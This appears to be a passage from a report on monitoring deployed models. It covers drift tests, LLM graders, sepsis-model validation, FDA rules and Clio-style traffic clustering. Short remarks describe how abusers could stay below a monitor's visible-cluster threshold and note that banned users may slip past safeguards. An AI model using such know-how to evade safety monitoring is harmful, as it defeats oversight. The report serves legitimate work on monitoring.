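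Prompts also change because users adapt to the system. Customers who learn that the assistant handles long messages badly will write shorter ones, and the reference period will no longer represent current traffic. A fixed limit such as 2% is then safer than a comparison with past scores, because it does not depend on the reference period.

An alarm also has more possible causes. Xie lists changes in prompts, the model, retrieval, tools, user feedback and the rules for refusing requests. WATCH would misclassify some of them. For example, if the provider updates the model while customers keep asking the same questions, only the main monitor raises an alarm, and WATCH attributes it to concept drift even though the correct answers haven't changed. The shop can tell a model update from concept drift by rerunning its stored test prompts. Xie adds that after an alarm, the operator may have to suspend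 earlier guarantees about the system's uncertainty and rebuild them from new data.

### Late labels and selective samples

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test also works when labels arrive late and in batches. But the delays calculated above are measured in graded cases, so if grading takes ten days, the alarm comes ten days later. For hospital models, the true outcome may not be known for months. Late labels cause bias when the delay depends on the result. If the shop's agents grade routine answers the same day but leave disputed refunds for a manager, the early results will look too good.

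The guarantee applies only to the answers that the shop grades, which may not represent the rest. If the shop grades only conversations that led to complaints, the failure rate among them might be 10% while the overall rate is 2%. By the table above, the alarm would come after about 47 cases. Leaving out conversations that the assistant passed to a human agent could make the measured failure rate too low, because these are often the hardest. The shop can grade more answers from one slice if it sets and records each answer's chance of selection beforehand and corrects for it in the calculation.

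### An automated grader that drifts

Human grading is slow, so many operators have another language model do it, and its mistakes distort the failure rate that the monitor measures. If the grader misses half of the bad refund promises, a true failure rate of 5% looks like 2.5%. At 2.5%, the gambler's score tends to shrink, so the alarm may never go off.

A small number of human grades can correct this. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) takes the automated grader's failure rate on many answers and adds the difference between the human and automated failure rates on a few. Suppose the grader marks 4% of 10,000 answers as failures. On another 400 answers, it marks 3.5% as failures and people mark 6%. The corrected estimate is 4 + (6 − 3.5) = 6.5%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the grader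 is, but a poor grader makes it less precise.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered questions from several benchmarks. At each step they had one human label and 15 unlabelled answers, and from step 200 they added harder questions. The running risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method using only the human labels. The quality of the grader made a larger difference, with the alarm coming at step 509 on average when a small model was the grader and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. False alarms stayed below the target of 15%.

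Because people keep grading new answers, this correction still works if the grader changes. An operator that treats a strong model's grades as the truth lacks this protection. If the provider updates that model, the product's scores may fall even though the product hasn't changed. Li proposes an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of answers that people have graded once. The current grader regrades them at regular intervals, and a separate betting score tracks the gap between its grades and the human ones. Changes in the product cannot affect these answers, so a growing gap suggests that the grader has changed. Li attributes a product alarm to the grader if the anchor alarm comes before it or within a set number of cases after it.

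In Li's experiments, the rule gave the correct verdict in all 60 runs in which one version of Google's Gemini replaced another as the grader. A stricter grading prompt was harder to identify because it also lowered the product's scores. With a waiting period of 300 cases, the rule gave the correct verdict in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset of text summaries. A well-calibrated Page–Hinkley test, an older method, kept false alarms low but detected the version change only 8% of the time.

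The rule has two weaknesses that matter to the shop. If the product gets worse at about the same time as the grader changes, the rule returns the verdict "grader" by design, and somebody has to regrade recent answers by hand to find the real fault. Concept drift can also make the human grades outdated. After the shop changes its return period, a grader that applies the new policy correctly will disagree with the old human grades and look as if it has drifted.

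### When no alarm sounds

A month without an alarm does not prove that the failure rate is below 2%. The sample may be too small, the grader may miss failures, or the rate may be 3%, which this bet often fails to detect. To support the claim that the rate is below 2%, the shop has to test and reject the hypothesis that it is 2% or higher.

The shop can show that the failure rate is below 2% by reversing the bet. A gambler now bets against the claim that the rate is 2% or more, expecting it to be 1%. Her money is multiplied by 0.5 after a failure and by 0.99/0.98 after a success. When she reaches 20 euros, the shop can say that the rate is below 2%. If the rate has been at or above 2% throughout, the chance of the shop ever saying this is at most 5%. If the true rate is 1%, reaching 20 euros takes about 960 graded cases, five times as many as detecting a rise to 5%. Even with no failures,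 it takes 296.

A confidence sequence combines both tests. The shop places a separate bet against every possible failure rate and drops a rate once the gambler betting against it reaches 20. The remaining rates form an interval, which usually narrows as the shop grades more answers. If the whole interval is below 2%, the evidence supports the claim. If the whole interval is above 2%, the shop should withdraw the claim. If the interval includes 2%, the shop needs more evidence. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the same approach to language models, using automated scores to reduce the number of answers that need a full grade.

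*CELEUS* assumes a fixed model. If the system changes, the interval describes an average over the whole period, so the shop has to start a new interval for each window, and each one has its own chance of error. The shop also needs more graded answers when the true failure rate is close to the limit. If the true rate is 1.9%, the shop would need more than 100,000 graded answers to show that it is below 2%, even with the best-chosen bet.

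## Hospital prediction models: patient groups and late outcomes

A medical device's intended use is a formal statement of the condition, the patients, the setting and the user. Unlike the kitchen shop, which wrote its own description of intended use and could change it at any time, a device manufacturer submits the statement to a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and has to show that the product works for that use. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* gives the example of TriVerity, a blood test with an AI component that the FDA authorised in 2025. Its intended use is to help triage emergency-department patients with suspected sepsis. Running the test on patients already in intensive care would fall outside that use, and the evidence behind the authorisation would not cover them.

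Each phrase in such a statement covers many kinds of patient, which a hospital can turn into slices. "Emergency-department patients" includes people aged 20 and 90, men and women, and every ethnic group in the area. They may come to a large university hospital or a small rural one, and the two hospitals' laboratories use different equipment. "Suspected sepsis" ranges from mild infection to shock. Dolin and colleagues warn that differences in demographics, site and equipment can widen disparities in diagnosis.

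A large patient group can still provide little evidence about a model's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, because sensitivity depends only on the patients who have the disease. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) analysed 103,818 visits to MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. Only 30 of those visits involved an Asian patient with sepsis. If a model caught 18 of those 30 cases, its true sensitivity for Asian patients could plausibly lie between about 42% and 77%.

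### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score throughout their stay. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It had no FDA review or third-party testing before its first release, according to a STAT newsletter reposted as *Breaking News* (2022), so hospitals had no authorised statement of intended use to test it against.

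Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. AUC measures how well the model separates patients who will develop sepsis from those who will not, and guessing would give 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 27,697 patients with 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

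Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 cases (67%). Only about 12% of flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already given antibiotics in time in most of the 843 cases. They had not treated the other 183 promptly, which is one such case for every 38 flagged stays.

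Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had not done the tuning that should come before real use. A higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also counted the 183 patients as a benefit, since staff might otherwise have missed them.

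The argument about thresholds explains only part of the result. A score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range and missed 67% of the cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more. The AUC does not depend on the threshold. A better explanation is that Epic and the researchers were predicting different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

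The timing of the predictions matters as much as the definition. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the same model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital and varied only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
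| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. In 85% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria. Counting predictions made after such a sign credits the model with what the doctor already knew. When those predictions were excluded, the model did no better than chance. The doctors' orders may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, because early predictions are also based on fewer test results.

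### A model that changed, or evidence that never applied

Drift is a fall in performance from an earlier level at the same site. Wong and colleagues had no earlier level to compare with, so the AUC of 0.63 does not show that the model got worse. Michigan was not among the three organisations whose data Epic used to develop the model, so Epic's evidence might never have applied there.

Suppose a developer reports an AUC of 0.80, but a hospital measures 0.65 in its first month and 0.64 a year later. The developer's evidence failed to transfer, which accounts for 0.15 of the drop, and drift accounts for only 0.01. A monitor that compares the hospital's results with those from its first month would not raise an alarm, because the model was already performing poorly then. Dolin and colleagues therefore describe a second test, which checks whether performance is below a fixed minimum, regardless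 of past performance. The model would fail that test in its first month if the hospital had set a minimum above 0.65.

Later studies suggest that differences between hospitals alone could explain most of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, among nine hospitals, the first version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Wong and colleagues (2026) ran the same version in the background at four health systems, where its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a wider range for earlier outside tests, from 0.47 to 0.83, although these also differed in method.

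The model may also have drifted. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by STAT in which the algorithm's predictive value fell significantly over time. A hospital where the evidence never applied needs a local test before it switches the alerts on, whereas drift requires repeated tests afterwards.

### The second version

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new version replaced the original formula with a large set of decision trees and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. It also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition from 2016. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. The change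 in definition was concept drift for hospitals that adopted Sepsis-3.

In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 visits to four health systems, starting when each system switched to it. To compare the health systems, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
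| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and the results largely supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The 2021 result is therefore a poor guide to the current product's performance. At Michigan, the new version would flag about 19% of visits to catch 60% of cases, whereas the old one flagged 18% of stays to catch 33%. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and included different patients.

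Each hospital has to test for itself because the required score differs between hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins before admission than sepsis that begins in hospital, which is harder to recognise. But they did not measure emergency, ward and intensive-care patients separately, so they have no result for the groups that may matter most. They did compare patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departure from that pattern.

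Leaving out some cases makes the results look better than they would be in practice. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. At Michigan, these were 30% of all cases, so a model that caught 60% of the rest caught only about 42% overall. False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

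These results apply only to the second version, which is adjusted to each hospital. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using this version and more than 100 organisations still using the first. The study also gives only one AUC per site for the whole period, so it can't show whether accuracy declined over time.

### Waiting for the outcome

A hospital cannot grade a prediction until it knows what happened to the patient. In Kamran and colleagues' data, the median stay was 86 hours for patients without sepsis and 268 hours for those with it. If a hospital graded its April patients on 1 May and included only those who had gone home, it would undercount sepsis. If it used deaths within 30 days as the outcome, it would have to wait until 30 May for patients admitted on 30 April, and a fault that began on 1 April would by then be two months old.

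The usual remedy is a surrogate, an earlier or cheaper measurement used in place of the outcome. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days in place of a 90-day outcome. Surrogates save time but introduce errors, and their relation to the real outcome can drift. The Michigan researcher had criticised the use of billing codes in Epic's original evaluation.

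### When a successful alert changes the outcome

An alert is supposed to make doctors act, and if they succeed, the predicted event does not happen. The alert is then counted as a false alarm, so a useful model can look inaccurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop a dangerous complication without the model. The model flags 150 patients, including 60 of the 100, so its sensitivity is 60% and 40% of its alerts are correct. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 60 complications. The records now contain 70 complications, 30 of them among flagged patients. Measured sensitivity has dropped to 43% and the share of alerts counted as correct to 20%, although the model has not changed. A manager relying on these figures might switch off a model that had helped prevent 30 complications.

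*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes the opposite danger. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, and doctors therefore stop offering them an effective treatment. Without it, the patients do badly, so the model still appears accurate. The paper argues that a lower AUC after release can be a good sign, and that the low score in the 2021 Michigan study might be an example.

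That explanation would not account for the model's poor result at Michigan. It is unclear how much doctors acted on the model during the study. Kamran and colleagues write that the hospital used a score of 6 for alerts, while Epic called the researchers' configuration hypothetical. In any case, successful alerts cannot explain the 1,709 cases in which the model gave no alert. To raise the sensitivity to even 50%, alerts would need to have prevented another 866 cases, more than the 843 that the model correctly flagged.

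Sepsis alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so help produce the label that makes the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

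### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts from some patients at random and measure the model on them. In the example above, a hospital would need around 100 complications, and therefore 1,000 patients without alerts, to estimate sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points. About 30 of those patients would suffer a complication that an alert could have prevented. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, see withholding alerts as an ethical problem once a model is part of standard care.

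A hospital can avoid the problem by running a new model silently, so that it calculates scores that nobody sees. This works before launch but gives no information about later years. The four health systems in the 2026 study could not run both versions silently at once because they already depended on the alerts for patient care.

Another option is to count only predictions made before any sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. With this restriction, the second version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This method avoids crediting the model for what doctors already knew, but it cannot count the cases that treatment prevented.

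Hospitals can also follow deaths or complications instead of the model's accuracy. These outcomes are what matter to patients, but they are hard to interpret. If deaths do not fall, the model may be poor, staff may be ignoring it, or the available treatment may not work. A fall in deaths may be due to the season or a new drug rather than the model.

Ansari and colleagues propose to calculate what would have happened without the model. Let E be the change in the complication rate that the model caused. The corrected share of correct alerts is

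P(complication | alert) − E / P(alert).

In the example, complications fell from 10% to 7% of patients, so E is −0.03. The model flagged 15% of patients, and 20% of them had a complication. The corrected share is 0.20 + 0.03/0.15 = 0.40, which is the true value.

The hospital cannot observe E directly because it does not know how many complications would have occurred without the model. It has to estimate E from the increase in the share of patients doctors treat and how much treatment lowers a patient's risk. If doctors treated 10% of patients before the launch and 25% after it, and treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points, then E is −0.20 × (0.25 − 0.10) = −0.03.

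In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the corrected estimates closely tracked the model's true performance, while the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40%. They have no results from hospital use. The method needs an estimate of the treatment's effect that isn't biased by hidden differences between treated and untreated patients, and no test can confirm the absence of such bias. It also assumes one prediction per patient, but the Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

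### The case for routine statistical testing

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests whose error rates they know. They cite a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after release. After the tests for changed data and reduced performance, the hospital looks for the patients most affected. It searches for the group G with the largest loss,

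M₀(G) − M₁(G),

among all groups above a minimum size. M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance on that group at release and now. The minimum size matters because the search would otherwise pick out a handful of unlucky patients. They also suggest recording whether each prediction was right and testing whether correct predictions now fall in different parts of the patient population. This can reveal a loss among older patients even if a gain among younger ones keeps the average steady.

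Scarce labels are the main obstacle to these checks, and Dolin and colleagues treat them as an open problem. Besides surrogates, they propose active learning, in which a program chooses which patients' records a doctor should review. One version selects the cases where the model is least certain, because errors are likely there. Another selects the cases that best reveal a difference between two periods, and its developers showed that the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

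They consider other approaches less suitable for hospitals. A model that keeps learning from new patients requires frequent labels and leaves regulators no fixed version to examine. Bayesian change-point detection, which continually updates the probability that a change has occurred, requires reliable prior estimates that hospitals rarely have. They also object that conformal methods cannot distinguish a change in patients from concept drift, although WATCH was designed to do that.

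The proposal is a position paper and includes no hospital trial. Most of the tests it lists are for a single comparison, so a hospital that repeated them every week would need anytime-valid tests. The tests also rely on the recorded outcome being the truth. If treatment has altered the outcomes, a statistically valid test will correctly detect a fall in measured performance, but the hospital may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

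### How the FDA handles change

The FDA's main tool for planned updates is the *predetermined change control plan*. In its application, a manufacturer describes the changes it plans, their risks, and how it will develop and test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a sepsis model every year on each hospital's patient data, and to release the new version only if it reaches an AUC of 0.80 and detects at least 55% of cases in every age group. Extending the model to children would be outside the plan and could require a new application.

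Such a plan deals with changes that the manufacturer makes. If patients or treatments change while the model stays the same, only monitoring can reveal the change. In draft guidance from January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA said that manufacturers should "in general" have a plan for monitoring performance after release, which is a recommendation rather than a requirement.

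FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) observed that manufacturers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The agency asked the public which metrics they use, where their data come from, what triggers a closer assessment and how they respond when performance falls. It was particularly interested in methods already in use at scale. It stated that the request was neither guidance nor a change of policy.

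*AI as health care*, an overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists final guidance on change control plans for all medical devices among the FDA's priorities for 2026 and describes new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance as still to come. Meanwhile, the FDA was relaxing its oversight of tools whose recommendations a clinician can check independently, so hospitals bear more of the responsibility for those tools.

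On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, not guidance, on devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. It also reports that the agency finds the intended use of such devices harder to confine, because they accept open-ended questions and can change through their prompts or retrieval. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers may also have to monitor the general-purpose model on which their product runs.

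The exchange would make sense only if the later monitoring took place, and there is little evidence so far that it does. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial. The search would miss any monitoring of other devices that manufacturers and hospitals did not publish.

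### Who should pay for monitoring

The FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One was *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and health systems. The Chamber warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also asked the FDA to consider whether providers can carry out the requirements in complex clinical work.

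Developers and hospitals each have a reason to leave the work of checking a model to the other. Epic argued in 2021 that each health system must choose its own threshold and accept extra work if it wants to catch more cases. A hospital can reply that it did not build the model, cannot freely inspect a proprietary product, and has no spare staff to validate it. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

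Neither the hospital nor the developer can fully check a model alone, because the hospital holds the outcomes and only the developer can see how the model was built and compare all the sites that use it. In the 2026 study, each health system analysed its own patients by a common method and passed on only the results, which could be a way to divide the work. But the study relied on research staff at large health systems and was published almost a year after the last patient visit in its data.

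## General-purpose assistants: choosing slices when uses are open-ended

Unlike a sepsis test, a general-purpose assistant has no formal statement of intended use that an operator could divide into slices. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and university researchers, reports that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. An operator can still choose slices to measure separately, based on its own rules about what the assistant is for, the traffic, the harm a bad answer could do, and the cases in which the assistant often fails.

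Whether questions about medicine doses get their own slice depends on how the operator chooses slices. The provider's documentation may mention health only in a warning to see a doctor. In the traffic, dose questions might be one message in 500, too few to appear among the main uses. A search for high error rates would find them only if the operator had already graded enough of them. A list of possible harms would put them near the top, because a wrong dose can kill. But such a list doesn't show how common each use is, and it covers only the harms somebody thought to include. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o, for example, did not measure sycophancy.

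Practitioners have not settled how to combine these sources. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants asked whether monitoring should be based on the level of risk or the particular use. One said it "changes the stakes" whether the users are, for example, children or doctors.

### Forbidden uses and their neighbours

Forbidden uses need slices too, because people still attempt them. Anthropic, for example, prohibits using Claude for political campaigning and sexually explicit content. The correct response in these slices is usually a refusal. A participant told Rao and colleagues that many organisations do not check whether people use their models for forbidden purposes such as generating child sexual abuse material.

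Each forbidden use also needs a slice of similar but permitted requests, because a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on the forbidden ones. Using *Clio*, Anthropic's tool for analysing traffic, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found that the company's safety classifiers, programs that flag harmful conversations, wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

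### How Clio groups conversations

Clio finds groups of similar conversations without a preset list of topics. Suppose a user asks in German whether her father can take his blood-pressure tablets in the evening instead of the morning.

1. A Claude model summarises the request in English, leaving out names and other identifying details: "The user asked for advice on the timing of a relative's medication." It also records attributes such as the language, and a program counts the turns.
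2. An embedding model converts the summary into 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into k clusters. It assigns each summary to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats.
4. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from each remaining cluster and 50 from just outside it. It then writes a title and description that distinguish the two, again without private details. The title here might be "Advise on medication schedules".
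6. Another check by a model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Clio arranges the rest in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

A cluster becomes a slice once the operator measures something in it. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that safety classifiers flagged. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those of human reviewers on 200 conversations.

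### How accurate the clusters are

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations and matched each group to a topic, putting 94% of them under the right one, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical topics, partly because Claude was evasive about such material and partly because some topics overlapped.

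Staff also checked real conversations by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. They found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Most summary errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left some requests out. For example, a conversation that covers a holiday, a poem and a tax return may count only as travel planning.

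These figures support Clio's account of common uses but are much weaker evidence about rare ones, because the invented topics averaged almost 1,000 conversations each. Claude also wrote the test conversations that Claude models then summarised, so the test may miss weaknesses the models share. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

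Coverage also depends on whether the operator counts conversations or answers. Suppose 100 users have one conversation each, and 90 of them get one answer while the other ten, all programmers, get 40 answers each. Programming makes up 10% of the conversations but 82% of the answers. Tamkin and colleagues sampled by conversation for their general picture of use and by answer for their comparison of languages, so the two sets of shares measure different things.

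### What privacy thresholds remove

Clio's privacy measures appear to work well on ordinary traffic. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. But the measures also remove small clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one too small to keep.

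Suppose 40 people in a sample of a million ask what they can eat with a rare metabolic disease. If their conversations form their own cluster, Clio discards it. If k-means puts them in a larger cluster, that cluster gets a general title such as "Give diet advice", which doesn't mention the disease. Neither outcome depends on how dangerous a wrong answer would be.

For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the size thresholds and the final privacy check, and restricts the results to a small number of authorised staff. It does not publish the number of clusters, because abusers could use it to estimate how much they could do before forming a visible cluster. An outsider who builds slices from the published clusters therefore cannot know how small a use must be to be left out. The published results also exclude business customers and developers using the API, and Clio does not support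 analysis by geography.

Stronger privacy guarantees can remove much more. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google measured the loss with *Urania*, a system similar to Clio that provides *differential privacy*, which limits how much adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any published result. The limit is a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Urania adds random noise to each cluster's size, skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold, and describes the rest using only common keywords.

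Liu and colleagues ran Urania on public chats and compared its topics with those from a version without privacy protection.

| Privacy level | ε for clustering | Share of topics preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 8% |

Between the very low and low levels, the number of summaries fell by only 11%, but the share of topics fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically excludes certain types of conversation, though they could not tell which. The remaining descriptions still read well, and a language model judge preferred them to the unprotected ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that most topics were missing.

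Privacy limits a provider's ability to find small slices more than its ability to test them. For example, a provider can work with a specialist to write questions about rare metabolic diseases without reading any patient's conversations.

### ChatGPT's uses, sorted into fixed categories

Chatterji and colleagues sorted ChatGPT messages into preset categories. They drew one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, and software removed identifying details. A language model read each message with up to ten earlier ones and assigned it to one of 24 categories, which the researchers combined into seven topics. Nobody on the team read the messages. They checked the method by comparing the model's decisions with human ones on WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI researchers also used for replay.

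The shares of the five largest topics changed considerably in a year.

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% |

Suppose a provider's evidence in July 2024 had covered writing, practical guidance and technical help, which together made up 77% of traffic. A year later the same three slices would have covered only 58%, even if the provider had renewed every test on time. The traffic weights therefore need updating in every window. As of October 2026, these figures are over a year old and can't serve as current weights.

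A small share of messages can still involve many people. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, or roughly 50 million a day at the June 2025 volume of about 2.6 billion a day.

The sample also leaves out some of the people safety monitoring most needs to cover. It excludes users who gave their age as under 18, accounts OpenAI had banned, people who were not logged in, people who had opted out of model training, business and education plans, and deleted conversations. It therefore can't show whether children receive worse advice than adults or whether banned users had found a way around the safeguards. In the part of the study that linked use to occupation, the researchers saw only groups of at least 100 users. In their example, the system would have merged a group of 99 anaesthesiologists into a broader group or suppressed it.

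A fixed list makes it easy to compare one month with the next, but it has no category for a use nobody expected. Clio can form a new cluster for such a use, though its clusters may change from run to run. Neither method shows whether the assistant answered correctly. Chatterji and colleagues estimated user satisfaction, but the GPT-4o update had shown that users can be satisfied with harmful answers.

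### Searching for groups with many errors

Slice discovery starts from graded answers and looks for groups in which the assistant fails unusually often. *BehaviorBox* (2025) traces the task, under the name "slice finding", to Chung and colleagues' 2018 paper on their tool, Slice Finder. Early methods often relied on metadata, meaning properties already recorded for each case. A program can try each property and combination, such as "German" or "German and over 500 words", and list the groups above a minimum size that have the highest error rates. If nobody has recorded which messages contain a table, the search cannot discover that the assistant misreads tables.

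*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports such a search with language models. On a controlled test, a program called SliceLine found an 88% error rate among cases that had the property "long chain" but not "target late". Adding a third condition raised the rate to 95%. The paper treats these groups as candidates, not confirmed findings, and adds that a long combination is not evidence that each of its conditions explains the errors.

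Chance alone will make many groups of cases look faulty. Suppose the assistant fails on 10% of cases everywhere, and a program examines 1,000 groups of 20 cases. About 43 of the groups will have an error rate of 25% or more. The operator therefore has to grade fresh cases from a suspicious group before treating it as a fault, since regrading the original cases will mostly give the same result.

Later methods can look for patterns that nobody has recorded, but a person may then have to decide which errors belong together. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this work in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. A program selects errors that may share a pattern, a person judges whether they do, and the program uses the answers to choose the next ones. The most effective versions selected the errors whose membership in the slice was most uncertain. On several slices in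 a test of toxic-comment detection, these versions achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available membership labels. With 2,000 known errors, a person would check 40 to 200.

The saving applies only to sorting errors that the operator already knows about, and the experiment looked for slices that people had defined beforehand. Toxic-comment detection is also much easier to grade than open-ended advice. *BehaviorBox* notes that earlier methods mainly covered image classification and a few narrow language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. For a general-purpose assistant, slice discovery can suggest where to grade more answers, but it cannot show that the answers in the remaining traffic are sound.

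### How many cases each slice needs

If an operator grades n independent cases and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is approximately 3/n.

With 300 cases per slice, the bound is about 1%, so forty slices need 12,000 graded cases in every window. At three minutes a case, grading takes 600 hours, which would occupy nearly four full-time graders if the window is a month. The cases must be independent, so 300 answers from 50 conversations would not be enough.

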